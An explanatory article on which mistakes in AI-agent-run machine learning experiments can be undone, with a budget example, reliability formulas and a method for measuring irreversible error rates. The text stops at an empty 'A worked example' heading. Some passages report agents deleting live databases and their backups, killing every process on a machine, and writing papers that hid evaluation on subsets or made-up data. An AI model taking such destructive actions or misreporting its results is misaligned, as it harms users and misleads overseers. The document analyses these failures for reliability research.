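# Recoverable and irreversible errors in machine learning research

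## What makes a mistake in a machine learning experiment irreversible

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers change the data, the model or the training method, train the model again and measure whether it improved. Mistakes happen at every stage, but researchers can fix most of them in an afternoon by correcting a line of code and running it again. A few are irreversible because they destroy something a rerun can't restore, such as the only copy of a dataset or the one fair test of the finished model.

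The difference matters more now that AI agents do part of the work. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged code, managed graphics processors and ran compute-heavy experiments without human help, although they lacked the judgment to turn the results into good papers. Such an agent can easily retry a failed step many times, which is a great advantage as long as retrying repairs the damage. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) contrast agents with chatbots. A chatbot user who spots a wrong answer can discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas an agent that takes an irreversible action early has fewer ways to correct its mistakes later.

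### From idea to write-up

A typical experiment starts with an idea, for example that distorting the training pictures in a new way will make an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) more accurate. The researcher splits the labelled pictures into separate sets, writes the code and tries it in a short pilot run, only to expose bugs. The researcher then does the full training runs, usually several with different settings, selects the best model, tests only that one and writes up the result.

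Researchers split their data so that they can test a model on examples it has not learned from. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The model learns from the training set, and a sufficiently complex model can memorise that set without learning anything general, so a high training score is little evidence that it will do well on new data. Researchers compare candidate models on a validation set, which the model does not learn from directly but which they consult repeatedly during development. They hold out the test set for one unbiased estimate of the final model's performance. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) advises separating the test set at the start of a project and using it once, on a single model, at the end. If researchers choose between models by their test scores,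 the test set becomes a hidden part of training and no longer provides an independent measure.

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the training state, from which an interrupted run can continue. A compute budget is the fixed amount of processor time or money that a project may use. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

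### An agent with 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose an AI agent must improve an existing image classifier using a training set, 5,000 validation images, 10,000 test images and a compute budget of 1,000 GPU-hours. The test set is a realistic size, since the most common version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also has 10,000 test images, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*. A pilot run takes 2 GPU-hours and a full training run takes 100, so the budget covers at most ten full runs. The agent must deliver one classifier and report its accuracy on test images that played no part in choosing it.

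An error is recoverable if the project can still reach a valid result with its remaining resources, and irreversible if no retry within those resources can restore what was lost. Whether a result is valid depends on what the project has promised. Here the accuracy figure is half of the deliverable, so the client would lose something promised if the agent spoiled the test set. A client who wanted only the classifier would lose nothing.

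### What an irreversible error uses up

The most obvious irreversible mistake is destroying the only copy of a dataset, checkpoint or experiment log. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) records an extreme case in Beijing. An engineer who wanted room on a server for private purposes erased 89 terabytes of the company's models and datasets, which severely disrupted its AI work. That deletion was deliberate, but an ordinary mistaken write causes the same kind of loss on a smaller scale. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on shared systems, notes that a write often destroys the information needed to reverse it. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the command that deleted it, so recovery requires a copy made beforehand.

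When no copy exists, the project has to recreate what it lost, and the work this takes varies widely. About 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a large image collection, over several years. Sometimes only the procedure for making a dataset is lost. The exact steps that turned an older government collection into MNIST were lost, and *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them by tracing each digit to its source. The reconstructed version was close enough to the original to serve as a replacement.

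Consumables such as GPU-hours, money and calendar time are different because using them up is normal, and a failed run uses as much as a successful one. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which presents a theory of agents that must change course mid-task, treats the text an agent has generated and the time it has taken as sunk costs. It leaves them out of the agent's state on the grounds that they play no role in deciding how far to roll back. That is reasonable for the problem it studies, but in a project with a hard cap on resources, past use determines whether the agent has enough left to go back at all.

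Information differs from the other cases because reading it can be irreversible. If the agent runs its candidate models on the 10,000 test images and looks at the scores, every file is still intact, but the agent's choices are no longer independent of those images. Schemes for classifying agent actions tend to miss this because they look for changes in the outside world. Zhai and colleagues put reading a file among the actions that never need undoing. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility, and by default they place any tool that its maker has credibly marked as read-only in the most harmless class. That is correct for most files, but for a held-out test set, reading does the damage.

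Zhai and colleagues note that an agent's knowledge can always be rolled back by cutting its context, the text it is working from, to an earlier point. An agent that has seen a test score can therefore be made to forget it, unlike a human researcher. This works only if the score doesn't survive elsewhere, such as in a log the agent will reread, in the choice of which checkpoint to keep, or in a supervisor's memory. And if the supervisor orders the rollback only when the score is disappointing, the rollback is itself a way of selecting on the test set.

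### Irreversible for whom

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the actor can write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Because of the second requirement, the same mistake can be reversible for one actor and irreversible for another. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, likewise counts deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the system does not control that store, even if the store's owner has copies.

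In two accidents from 2026, agents deleted a database and its backups, and the hosting provider was able to restore the data. Neither accident involved machine learning research, but the same kind of loss and recovery can happen there. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a coding agent that was supposed to clean up duplicate cloud resources but instead deleted a course platform's live database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with its automatic snapshots. Grigorev could find no backup in his own console, but the cloud provider's support staff found one and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get their help, he had to buy a support plan that added roughly 10% to his bill. Two months later, an agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm, in nine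 seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the founder had begun rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails when the hosting company, which keeps its own disaster backups, restored the data.

In both cases the provider could undo the deletion, but the agent and the customer could not. Neither customer knew that a copy existed or had any right to count on it, so these cases don't show that such losses are usually recoverable. A project that sorts its risks in advance should count only the copies it knows of and can reach.

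Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on how much compute is left. Suppose the agent deletes its best checkpoint after using 400 of its 1,000 GPU-hours, and retraining the model takes 100. The agent can still recover. At hour 950 it no longer has enough compute to retrain, though a laboratory with spare processors could start another run. Retraining also produces a slightly different model. Lones warns that many models are unstable, so that training one twice yields noticeably different performance. This difference doesn't matter if the claim is about the training method, but it does if the claim is about that specific set of weights because somebody has already tested them or built on them.

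Judgments like these are hard to make consistently, even with written rules. When Sufi reviewed 148 tool ratings with an AI assistant's help, 75 matched the draft he and Waghmare had prepared. Some of the differences were over who could perform the recovery and whether an outsider might have been watching.

### Four questions, in order

For a given mistake in a given project, four questions settle most cases.

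1. Will someone notice the error in time?
2. Does an earlier, correct state survive?
3. Did any effect leave the workspace?
4. Is enough budget left to redo the work?

The questions are ordered by what each answer depends on. People look for a backup only after someone has noticed a problem. The budget comes last because the budget needed to redo the work depends on how far back the most recent good state is.

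Catching an error "in time" means catching it while the means of repair still exist, and those can disappear unnoticed. In the simplest case, from a paper on computer hardware called *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017), an error strikes just before a system saves its second checkpoint, and the system detects it just afterwards. The second checkpoint now contains the error, so the system has to recover from the first. If detection takes longer, more checkpoints will contain the error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) that in practice a system can keep only a fixed number of checkpoints, so an error detected too late becomes irrecoverable. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint every 10 GPU-hours and keeps the latest three, and something corrupts the training state at hour 35 of a run. The checkpoint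 from hour 30 is clean, but it is deleted when the agent saves the one from hour 60. Until then, the agent can go back to hour 30 and redo the work from there. After that, it has to restart the run from the beginning.

Having a saved state does not guarantee recovery. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) stress that a saved state is not necessarily a suitable place to resume, since continuing from unverified progress can carry old errors forward. In *Plumbline*, which describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a fault in converting or loading weights can make a run resume from a different state, usually without any error message. Restoring an old copy can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring the whole earlier file erased legitimate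 edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

A mistake in a machine learning experiment becomes irreversible when its effects leave the workspace, which is everything the project can reset by itself, including its files, its running processes and the agent's context. *L3M* (2026), a software framework for agents, has an undo function that restores the agent's state but, according to its documentation, cannot take back what people outside have already seen. In research, the effects that leave the workspace are mostly publications, such as papers, released model weights and entries on public leaderboards. A correction limits the harm, but some readers will have acted on the first version and will never see the corrected one.

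The budget question has a simple arithmetic form. Let B be the compute budget, t the hours already used when someone notices the error, and c the cost of the cheapest route from a surviving correct state to a valid result. The project can afford the repair only if

t + c ≤ B.

For the agent, B is 1,000. If the repair takes one full training run, c is 100 and the agent must notice the error by hour 900. If the error has spoiled a comparison between five settings, the agent must repeat all five runs, so c rises to 500 and the deadline becomes hour 500.

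The table applies the questions to ten mistakes in the agent's project. The agent has used 400 GPU-hours unless a row gives another figure. In every row, the code has a full version history, only one copy of the images exists, and there are no spare test images. A dash means that an earlier answer made the question unnecessary.

| Mistake | Noticed in time? | Earlier state survives? | Effect left the workspace? | Budget left to redo it? | Class |
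|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training script crashes at the start | Yes, at once | Yes | No | Yes, minutes | Recoverable |
| Learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) ten times too high | Yes, from the training curve | Yes, code and data | No | Yes, at most 100 GPU-hours | Recoverable |
| Agent kills every program on its machine, itself included | Yes | Yes, the last checkpoint | No | Yes, the hours since that checkpoint | Recoverable |
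| Brightness scaling uses averages over all images, test images included | Yes, before the final test | Yes, the raw images | No | Yes, the affected runs | Recoverable |
| Agent deletes its best checkpoint | Yes | Yes, code and data | No | Yes, 100 GPU-hours | Recoverable until hour 900 |
| Script overwrites the training images | Yes | No | – | – | Irreversible |
| Agent scores several models on the test images and keeps the best | Yes, from the logs | No, the scores have shaped the choice | – | – | Irreversible |
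| Bug attaches wrong labels to training images; found at hour 950 | No | Yes | No | No, 50 GPU-hours remain | Recoverable when made, irreversible when found |
| Agent keeps launching needless experiments until hour 1,000 | No | Yes | No | No | Recoverable at first, irreversible by the end |
| Paper reports accuracy on a subset of the test images as accuracy on all of them | No, a reader finds it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a correction | Irreversible |

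Several of these have happened. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real research tasks, an agent noticed duplicate processes and, to clean up, issued a command to terminate every Python program on the system, including its own. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover known findings, lists as one type of failure agents that cannot stop launching unnecessary experiments. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found automated research systems evaluating on part of a dataset, or on made-up data, and then writing papers that did not mention it.

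How serious a mistake looks when it happens does not show whether it is recoverable. A bad learning rate can use up a tenth of the whole budget and still be recoverable. The test-set peek is irreversible, though it takes only a few minutes of processor time and raises no error message. Some irreversible mistakes can be made recoverable with a little preparation. If there were a second copy of the training images on another disk, the overwritten dataset could be restored. Fresh test images would make the peek recoverable too, and occasionally they turn up by luck. Researchers had never received 50,000 of the digits in MNIST's original test set, so Yadav and Bottou could use them as an untouched test after 25 years of experiments on the other 10,000. Most projects have no such reserve unless they set one aside.

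### Errors that nobody notices

The bug behind the mislabelled images in the table takes one line to correct, and the raw images and the code are safe. If it had been found at hour 150, after one full run, recovery would have taken 100 of the remaining 850 GPU-hours. The loss became lasting because training continued on wrong labels for another 800 hours. An unnoticed error keeps using up the resources needed to repair it, and it spreads into everything built on top of it, including checkpoints, comparisons and the choice of the next experiment.

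Errors of this sort are common in training. Wen and colleagues checked five recent language models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent, meaning that the run continued and the training loss kept falling. They also cite an older study of 400 failures sampled from a Microsoft computing platform. Failures during model evaluation, near the end of the job, made up 24% of the sample but accounted for 81% of the wasted processor time.

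Agents can also overlook evidence of an error that they already have. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents step by step. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. "Beyond recovery" here means only that the agent never did recover. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without a message at step 2, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before discovering the error at step 23. Nothing had been physically lost, and moving the files would presumably have been easy even then, but the agent had failed to notice the error and react in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems.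 In 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs in that study, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A mistake is irreversible if the project could not put it right even if someone pointed it out the moment after it happened. An agent that destroys data it has not backed up has made an irreversible error. Training on wrong labels until the budget runs out leaves the project with the same outcome, but that error was recoverable because the agent could have corrected it if someone had noticed in time. The two kinds of error need different remedies, since backups don't help with a bug that nobody sees, and closer checking can't restore a test set that the agent has already used to choose a model. Any calculation of how far retrying can take an agent therefore has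 to include both the share of errors that nothing can undo and, separately, the rate at which the agent notices and repairs the rest.

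## How to calculate the limit that irreversible errors set

Suppose the agent in the image-classifier project needs 100 steps to finish, where a step is one action such as editing a file, launching a run or choosing between two models. At each step it has a 2% chance of making an error that would spoil the result if it stayed in place. If the agent never repairs anything, it succeeds only when all 100 steps go right. Write q for the error rate and n for the number of steps, and assume for now that an error at one step makes errors at other steps neither more nor less likely. The chance of success is then

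(1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.02 and n = 100, that comes to about 13%.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the length of task an agent can manage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive that an agent succeeds with probability s on tasks of about ln s / ln(1 − q) steps. An agent with a 2% error rate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 34-step task. Halving the error rate to 1% doubles that length to about 69 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea to time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. If every minute carries the same risk of failure, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

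Sinha and colleagues state that their derivation assumes the agent cannot correct errors, so a single error ruins the task. This assumption is too pessimistic for most research work, where agents fix crashes and typing errors all the time.

### Adding recovery

Let u be the irreversible share, the fraction of errors that nothing can undo, and let R be the repair rate, the fraction of the remaining errors that the agent notices and repairs. An error does lasting harm if it is irreversible, which has chance u, or if it is recoverable and the agent misses it, which has chance (1 − u)(1 − R). The chance of success becomes

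(1 − q[u + (1 − u)(1 − R)])ⁿ.

With u = 0.1 and R = 0.9, the agent's chance rises from 13% to 68%. If it repaired every recoverable error (R = 1), the second term would vanish and leave

(1 − qu)ⁿ.

The limit on the success rate is 82% at u = 0.1 and 55% at u = 0.3. At u = 0.3, even an agent that fixes every recoverable error fails 45% of the time, because 30% of its errors destroy something that debugging can't restore.

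The limit is easier to understand as a task length. With q = 0.02 and u = 0.1, an agent without repair has an even chance of completing a 34-step task. Perfect repair raises this to 346 steps, about ten times as many. Recovery can lengthen the feasible task by a factor of at most about 1/u. This approximation is close unless q is large. The exact factor is 10.1 in this example, but it would be 13.5 if the error rate were 50%.

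For a fixed u, the limit also falls as the project gets longer. With perfect repair and u = 0.1, the success rate over 1,000 steps is about 14%, roughly what the agent started with over 100 steps and no repair. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting their surroundings, likewise says that such an agent, given unlimited time, will eventually enter an irreversible state unless it can avoid those states completely. This holds only if the risk per step doesn't shrink too fast, so an agent that kept getting more careful could avoid irreversible states indefinitely. Regular resets would limit the risk, but only if they restore what the agent lost.

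Computer architects will recognise the formula as Amdahl's law, named after the engineer who argued in 1967 that adding processors could speed up a program only so far. Some of a program has to run in sequence, and extra processors do nothing for that part. If the sequential share is f and the number of processors is N, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N),

while for an agent with a small error rate

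gain in task length ≈ 1 / (u + (1 − u)(1 − R)).

The irreversible share replaces the sequential share, and the miss rate 1 − R replaces 1/N, so a repair rate of 90% corresponds to ten processors and 99% to a hundred. At u = 0.1, these repair rates lengthen the feasible task by factors of 5.3 and 9.2. Going from 90% to 99% therefore requires a tenfold cut in misses but less than doubles the gain.

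HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts how Amdahl used the argument. He put the sequential share of real programs at about 40%, thought that programmers might halve it but would probably never cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that the greatest possible speed-up was between five and seven. His bound depended on his guess about how far the sequential share could fall. Similarly, 1/u is the limit for a project as it is currently set up, and copying the only dataset to a second disk would change both u and the limit.

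Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, analysed this problem in fault-tolerant hardware. The systems carried a duplicate so that no single fault should stop them, but a few critical single faults still did. Arnold showed that even a small number of such faults can severely shorten the average time to failure. Without repair, the agent's average time to a ruinous error is 50 steps. Perfect repair would extend this without limit if every error were recoverable, but only to 500 steps at u = 0.1.

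### Whether to work on q, u or R

Improving the repair rate, R, helps most while the agent still misses many recoverable errors. Once it misses few, most of the remaining failures come from irreversible errors. Raising R by one percentage point gains more than lowering the irreversible share, u, by one point if the miss rate, 1 − R, is larger than u, and gains less if it is smaller. The same rule determines whether halving the miss rate gains more than halving u.

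The table shows the agent's chance of finishing 100 steps from three starting points, all with q = 0.02.

| Starting point | As it stands | Halve the miss rate | Halve u | Halve q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.1, R = 0.5 | 33% | 52% | 35% | 58% |
| u = 0.1, R = 0.9 | 68% | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| u = 0.3, R = 0.9 | 48% | 51% | 62% | 69% |

Halving q gives the best result in every row because it reduces both recoverable and irreversible errors. But a project has only partial control over q, which depends heavily on the model it uses, and halving q may mean waiting for a better model. The irreversible share is often easier to change. In the last row, halving u gains 14 percentage points without making the agent more skilful.

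### Retrying whole attempts

An agent can also abandon an attempt and start the whole task again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failed attempt does irreversible damage with chance w. If the first attempt fails harmlessly, the agent is back where it began, with the same chance P of succeeding eventually. So

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − w)P,

which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)w).

With p = 0.3, unlimited retries raise P to 68% if one failure in five does irreversible damage, 90% if one in twenty does, and 100% if none does. Unlimited retrying multiplies the odds of success by 1/w. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, which become 15 to 7 at w = 0.2. So w plays the same role for whole attempts as u does for single steps.

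No compute budget allows unlimited retries, but the first few attempts provide most of the benefit. At p = 0.3 and w = 0.2, the agent has a 64% chance of succeeding within five attempts, and unlimited further attempts would add only four percentage points. If every failure were recoverable, the chance of success within five attempts would be 83%. Both calculations assume that the agent can recognise a successful attempt without consulting the held-out test set.

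Running the attempts side by side is riskier than running them in turn. An agent working in sequence stops at its first success, whereas parallel agents all keep going, and any of them can destroy what they share. Suppose several agents with p = 0.3 and w = 0.2 work on one copy of the data, and the project succeeds if at least one agent succeeds and none does irreversible damage. With m agents the chance is

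(1 − (1 − p)w)ᵐ − ((1 − p)(1 − w))ᵐ.

The chance of success is 30% with one agent, 43% with two, 46% with three, 45% with four and only 22% with ten. Myers (2008), in *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems*, found a similar optimum for systems that keep working as long as enough of their components do. When such a system can't contain every fault, adding components beyond a certain number makes failure more likely. Research agents can avoid this problem if each has its own copy of whatever it could destroy, so that the damage doesn't affect the others.

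### Errors that become permanent while nobody notices

The calculation so far leaves out errors that are recoverable at first but can later become irreversible, like the wrong labels that the agent found too late. Many errors in machine learning are of this kind. In an appendix to their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues model them by giving a run three possible states: clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still repair) and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with chance q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with chance a, fails irreversibly with chance b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Each row of the transition table below shows where a run in one state goes next.

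| From | To clean | To contaminated | To irreversibly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | a | 1 − a − b | b |
| Irreversibly failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A contaminated run is in a race between repair and permanence. Repair comes first with chance

a / (a + b),

and the error becomes permanent with chance b/(a + b). The fraction of errors that end up irreversible is therefore partly a matter of speed. If b = 0.05, an agent that repairs an error with chance 0.05 per step loses half of its errors to permanence. Raising that chance to 0.25 reduces the loss to one in six, although the errors themselves are the same.

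Wang and colleagues give an example with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 over 100 steps. With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure, and only half of those are clean at the end. With a = 0.25, about 60% avoid it, and nearly all of those are clean. The shorter formula gives almost the same answer, a success rate of 61%, when R = a/(a + b) = 5/6 and u = 0. This substitution also connects the two models, with u as the share of errors that could not be undone even immediately and R as the chance that any other error is undone before it becomes irreversible.

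The constant b is a simplification, because many repairs have a fixed deadline. If the project deletes old checkpoints after k steps, the agent has k chances to notice the problem and notices it in time with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. The table compares a 20-step deadline with b = 0.05, under which an unrepaired error also stays repairable for 20 steps on average.

| Chance of repair per step (a) | Repaired in time, b = 0.05 | Repaired in time, 20-step deadline |
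|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 99.7% |

An agent that checks for errors often benefits much more from a guaranteed period in which repair stays possible than from a variable period with the same average length. The difference is small if the agent rarely checks.

When *a* rises, the cause is usually a signal from outside the model's own reasoning. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a ledger task in which it had to number each record. Partway through, Serval altered the model's last answer so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included an exact reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. In terms of the three-state model, *a* was close to zero without the reminder and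 close to one with it. However, the reminder came from a program that had access to the correct count, and research projects seldom have such a program. Qwen3-8B was also not using its reasoning mode.

Actual runs pass through more than three states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes software that groups the steps in an agent's logs into states such as planning or reading a result, counts how often runs move between them, and calculates the chance of reaching success before fatal failure. The formula for retrying whole attempts is the simplest case, with only one state besides success and fatal failure. More usefully, the software tests its assumptions by checking whether the last two states predict the next one better than the latest alone, and whether the predicted finishing times match the observed ones. In seven simulated agent systems, its predicted success rates were within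 about five percentage points of the rates in runs it had not used for fitting. Simulated logs are an easy test, so this result supports the arithmetic more than the claim that real agents behave this way.

### When one mistake leads to another

The formulas assume that an error doesn't change the agent's later error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning and little knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group they tested, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

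To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen fraction of the earlier answers in the models' conversation histories with wrong ones. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Long conversations also reduced accuracy when every earlier answer was correct. Larger models largely overcame that problem, but not self-conditioning. Self-conditioning plausibly occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes most likely continues with another mistake.

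Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They also suggest that leaving the models' earlier reasoning out of the history let each turn start fresh. Asking models to recheck their previous answers did not reliably help. Some improved at first, then ran out of room for text because the checking used so much.

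Other tests suggest that thinking does not fully solve the problem. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a wrong answer as if it were the model's own earlier reply, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by 37% on average on spatial reasoning problems, and by 36% on coding problems after five such replies. Gemini had a modest allowance of thinking text. In these tests the model could copy the earlier wrong answer, whereas in the running-total task it always has a new sum to do. An agent that retries a failed step is closer to the situation in *Pigeonholing*. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the direction of the effect is a better guide to newer models than its size is.

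Self-conditioning lowers the limit even if the agent repairs all the recoverable damage. If the first mistake made by the agent with q = 0.02 and u = 0.1 stays visible in its context and doubles its error rate to 4% from then on, its chance of finishing falls from 82% to 74%, even with perfect repair of the files. A full repair therefore includes removing the error from the agent's context. Sinha and colleagues found that showing models only the most recent turns improved their accuracy, but this works only if the task does not depend on anything older.

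In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) cleared the context after every move of a puzzle, giving the model a separate call for each move and no memory of earlier ones. This generally made models more reliable over long puzzles. But a model that sees only the current position cannot discover that an earlier move was wrong, so every uncaught error became irreversible. In the terms used here, clearing the context lowered q and pushed u towards 1. Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by letting the model plan several moves ahead where its answers disagreed, so that it could spot a contradiction before committing to a move.

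The independence assumption also matters for retries. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models were all more likely to write a failed command again once the failure was in their transcript. On 19% of test items they repeated it exactly, whereas none had chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from seeing the command, and the error message did little to counteract it. Such a model is less likely to succeed on its second attempt than on its first, so the formula for whole attempts, which uses the same p for each, overestimates the chance of success. Starting again in a fresh session brings the attempts closer to independence.

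### Hard steps and unequal stakes

Even if errors don't cause one another, they may cluster. Pushkin and Abbé compared two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini had a low error rate at every step. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, the model made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few. A majority vote among many answers worked for the first puzzle but failed for the second, because the model kept choosing the same wrong move. Different models found different steps hard, so asking another model may help when asking the same one again doesn't.

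An average error rate doesn't show how the risk varies between steps. If 96 of the agent's 100 steps are safe and four have a 50% chance of error, the average is still 2%, but the chance of success without repair is 6%, instead of the 13% it would be if every step had a 2% risk. Differences between projects can raise the chance of success instead. If half of all projects are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 4%, the average is again 2%, but 51% of projects succeed. For this reason, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, a pattern across many tasks can't reveal how the risk changes within one of them.

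The formula for retries is just as sensitive to such differences. A success rate of 30% could mean that the agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, or that it always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Retrying helps in the first case but not in the second, where each further attempt at a task the agent can't solve risks irreversible damage.

The formulas also treat every unrepaired error as total failure. A mistake in the colour of a chart does not ruin a classifier, so q should count only the errors that would spoil the result. Even those differ in severity. A spoiled test set still leaves the client with a usable model, whereas losing the only training images before any training has finished could end the project. It is better to do the calculation separately for each thing the project can't replace. If the agent has a 0.1% chance per step of looking at the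 test scores, there is about a 90% chance that the test set is still untouched after 100 steps. Multiplying the remaining 10% by the value of an unbiased accuracy figure gives the expected loss, which the project can compare with the effort of locking the test set away.

### When u changes

In practice, u rises as the budget runs out, because fewer mistakes can be undone. If u is 0.05 for the first 90 steps and 0.55 for the last ten, its average is 0.1 and the formula still gives the correct limit of about 82%. But more than half of the irreversible errors happen in the last ten steps, so a project with little time for supervision should save some of it for the end.

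Better models may also change the mix of errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, discusses an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are particularly bad at correcting without outside help. Deep errors are not necessarily irreversible, so the hypothesis is mainly about R, the repair rate. If a new model halved q from 2% to 1% but R fell from 90% to 70%, then at u = 0.1 its chance of finishing 100 steps would be 69%, compared with 68% for the old model. The hypothesis is only a proposed explanation for the mixed results of self-correction, but it is a reason to measure q, u and R again for each new model instead of assuming that only q has improved.

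### Retries that do damage

Finally, the recovery formula assumes that a repair either works or changes nothing. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks in which trying again made matters worse. In UndoBench, an agent's action succeeded but the confirmation got lost, and repeating the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models repeated a write that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56–74% of episodes. Attaching a unique label to every write, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. A research agent could make the same mistake by relaunching a 100-hour training run because no confirmation arrived. If the first run did start, the duplicate can use up a tenth of the agent's budget before anyone notices.

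To include such harm, let h be the chance that an attempted repair does irreversible damage. Even if the agent notices every recoverable error and tries to fix it, the fraction of errors that do lasting harm is then

u + (1 − u)h.

At u = 0.1 and h = 0.1, this is 19%, nearly double the irreversible share. The limit on success over 100 steps drops from 82% to 68%, and recovery can make the feasible task only about 5 times as long, instead of 10. Careless repairs at that rate lower the limit as much as missing one recoverable error in ten.

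## How to estimate the irreversible share from agent runs

The calculations so far used assumed values for q, u and R, which cannot be worked out from an agent's success rate alone. An agent with q = 0.02, u = 0.1 and R = 0.9 does lasting harm at 0.38% of its steps. An agent that makes errors at 0.38% of its steps and never repairs them does lasting harm at the same rate, so the two succeed equally often on tasks of any length. Better debugging could help the agent that never repairs its errors much more than the other. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find individual errors in the runs and establish what the agent could still have done about each one.

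### Restarting on both sides of an error

The most direct method is to resume the agent's run from the moment of an error, both with the error and without it. For the image-classifier project, this takes six steps.

1. Before the first run, write down what counts as a valid result, how much compute the agent may use and which backups it can reach.
2. Log every action, including every read of the test images, and save a snapshot after each step. The snapshot should hold the files, the running processes, the compute used so far and the agent's context.
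3. In every finished run, including the successful ones, mark the first error that would spoil the result if it stayed in place, and note whether the agent repaired it.
4. For each error that the agent did not repair, restart several times from the snapshot just before it. If none of these restarts reaches a valid result, the task may simply be too hard, and the error stays unclassified.
5. Restart several times from the snapshot just after the error, and tell the agent what went wrong.
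6. If at least one of the restarts in step 5 reaches a valid result within the remaining budget, count the error as recoverable but missed. If none does, count it as irreversible.

The hint in step 5 points the error out at once, as the definition of an irreversible error requires. Without the hint, the restarts would measure whether the agent notices the error, which is part of R. Giving the same hint 5, 10 or 20 steps later would show how quickly errors become permanent, the constant b in the three-state model.

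Snapshots can distort the measurement. Restarting from a snapshot taken before a deletion restores the deleted file, so counting such restarts as recoveries would make every error look recoverable. These restarts show only what the agent would have achieved without the error. The agent must not be able to access the snapshots itself, and a restarted run must resume with the compute it had left. The investigator also has to search the log for test-set peeks, since they won't show up in the final files.

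Too few restarts make the estimate of u too high. If an informed agent would repair an error 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance that five restarts all fail and a 3% chance that ten do. The investigator should therefore name what each apparently irreversible error destroyed. If the data and the test set are intact and enough compute remains, the error is probably just hard to repair.

### A worked example

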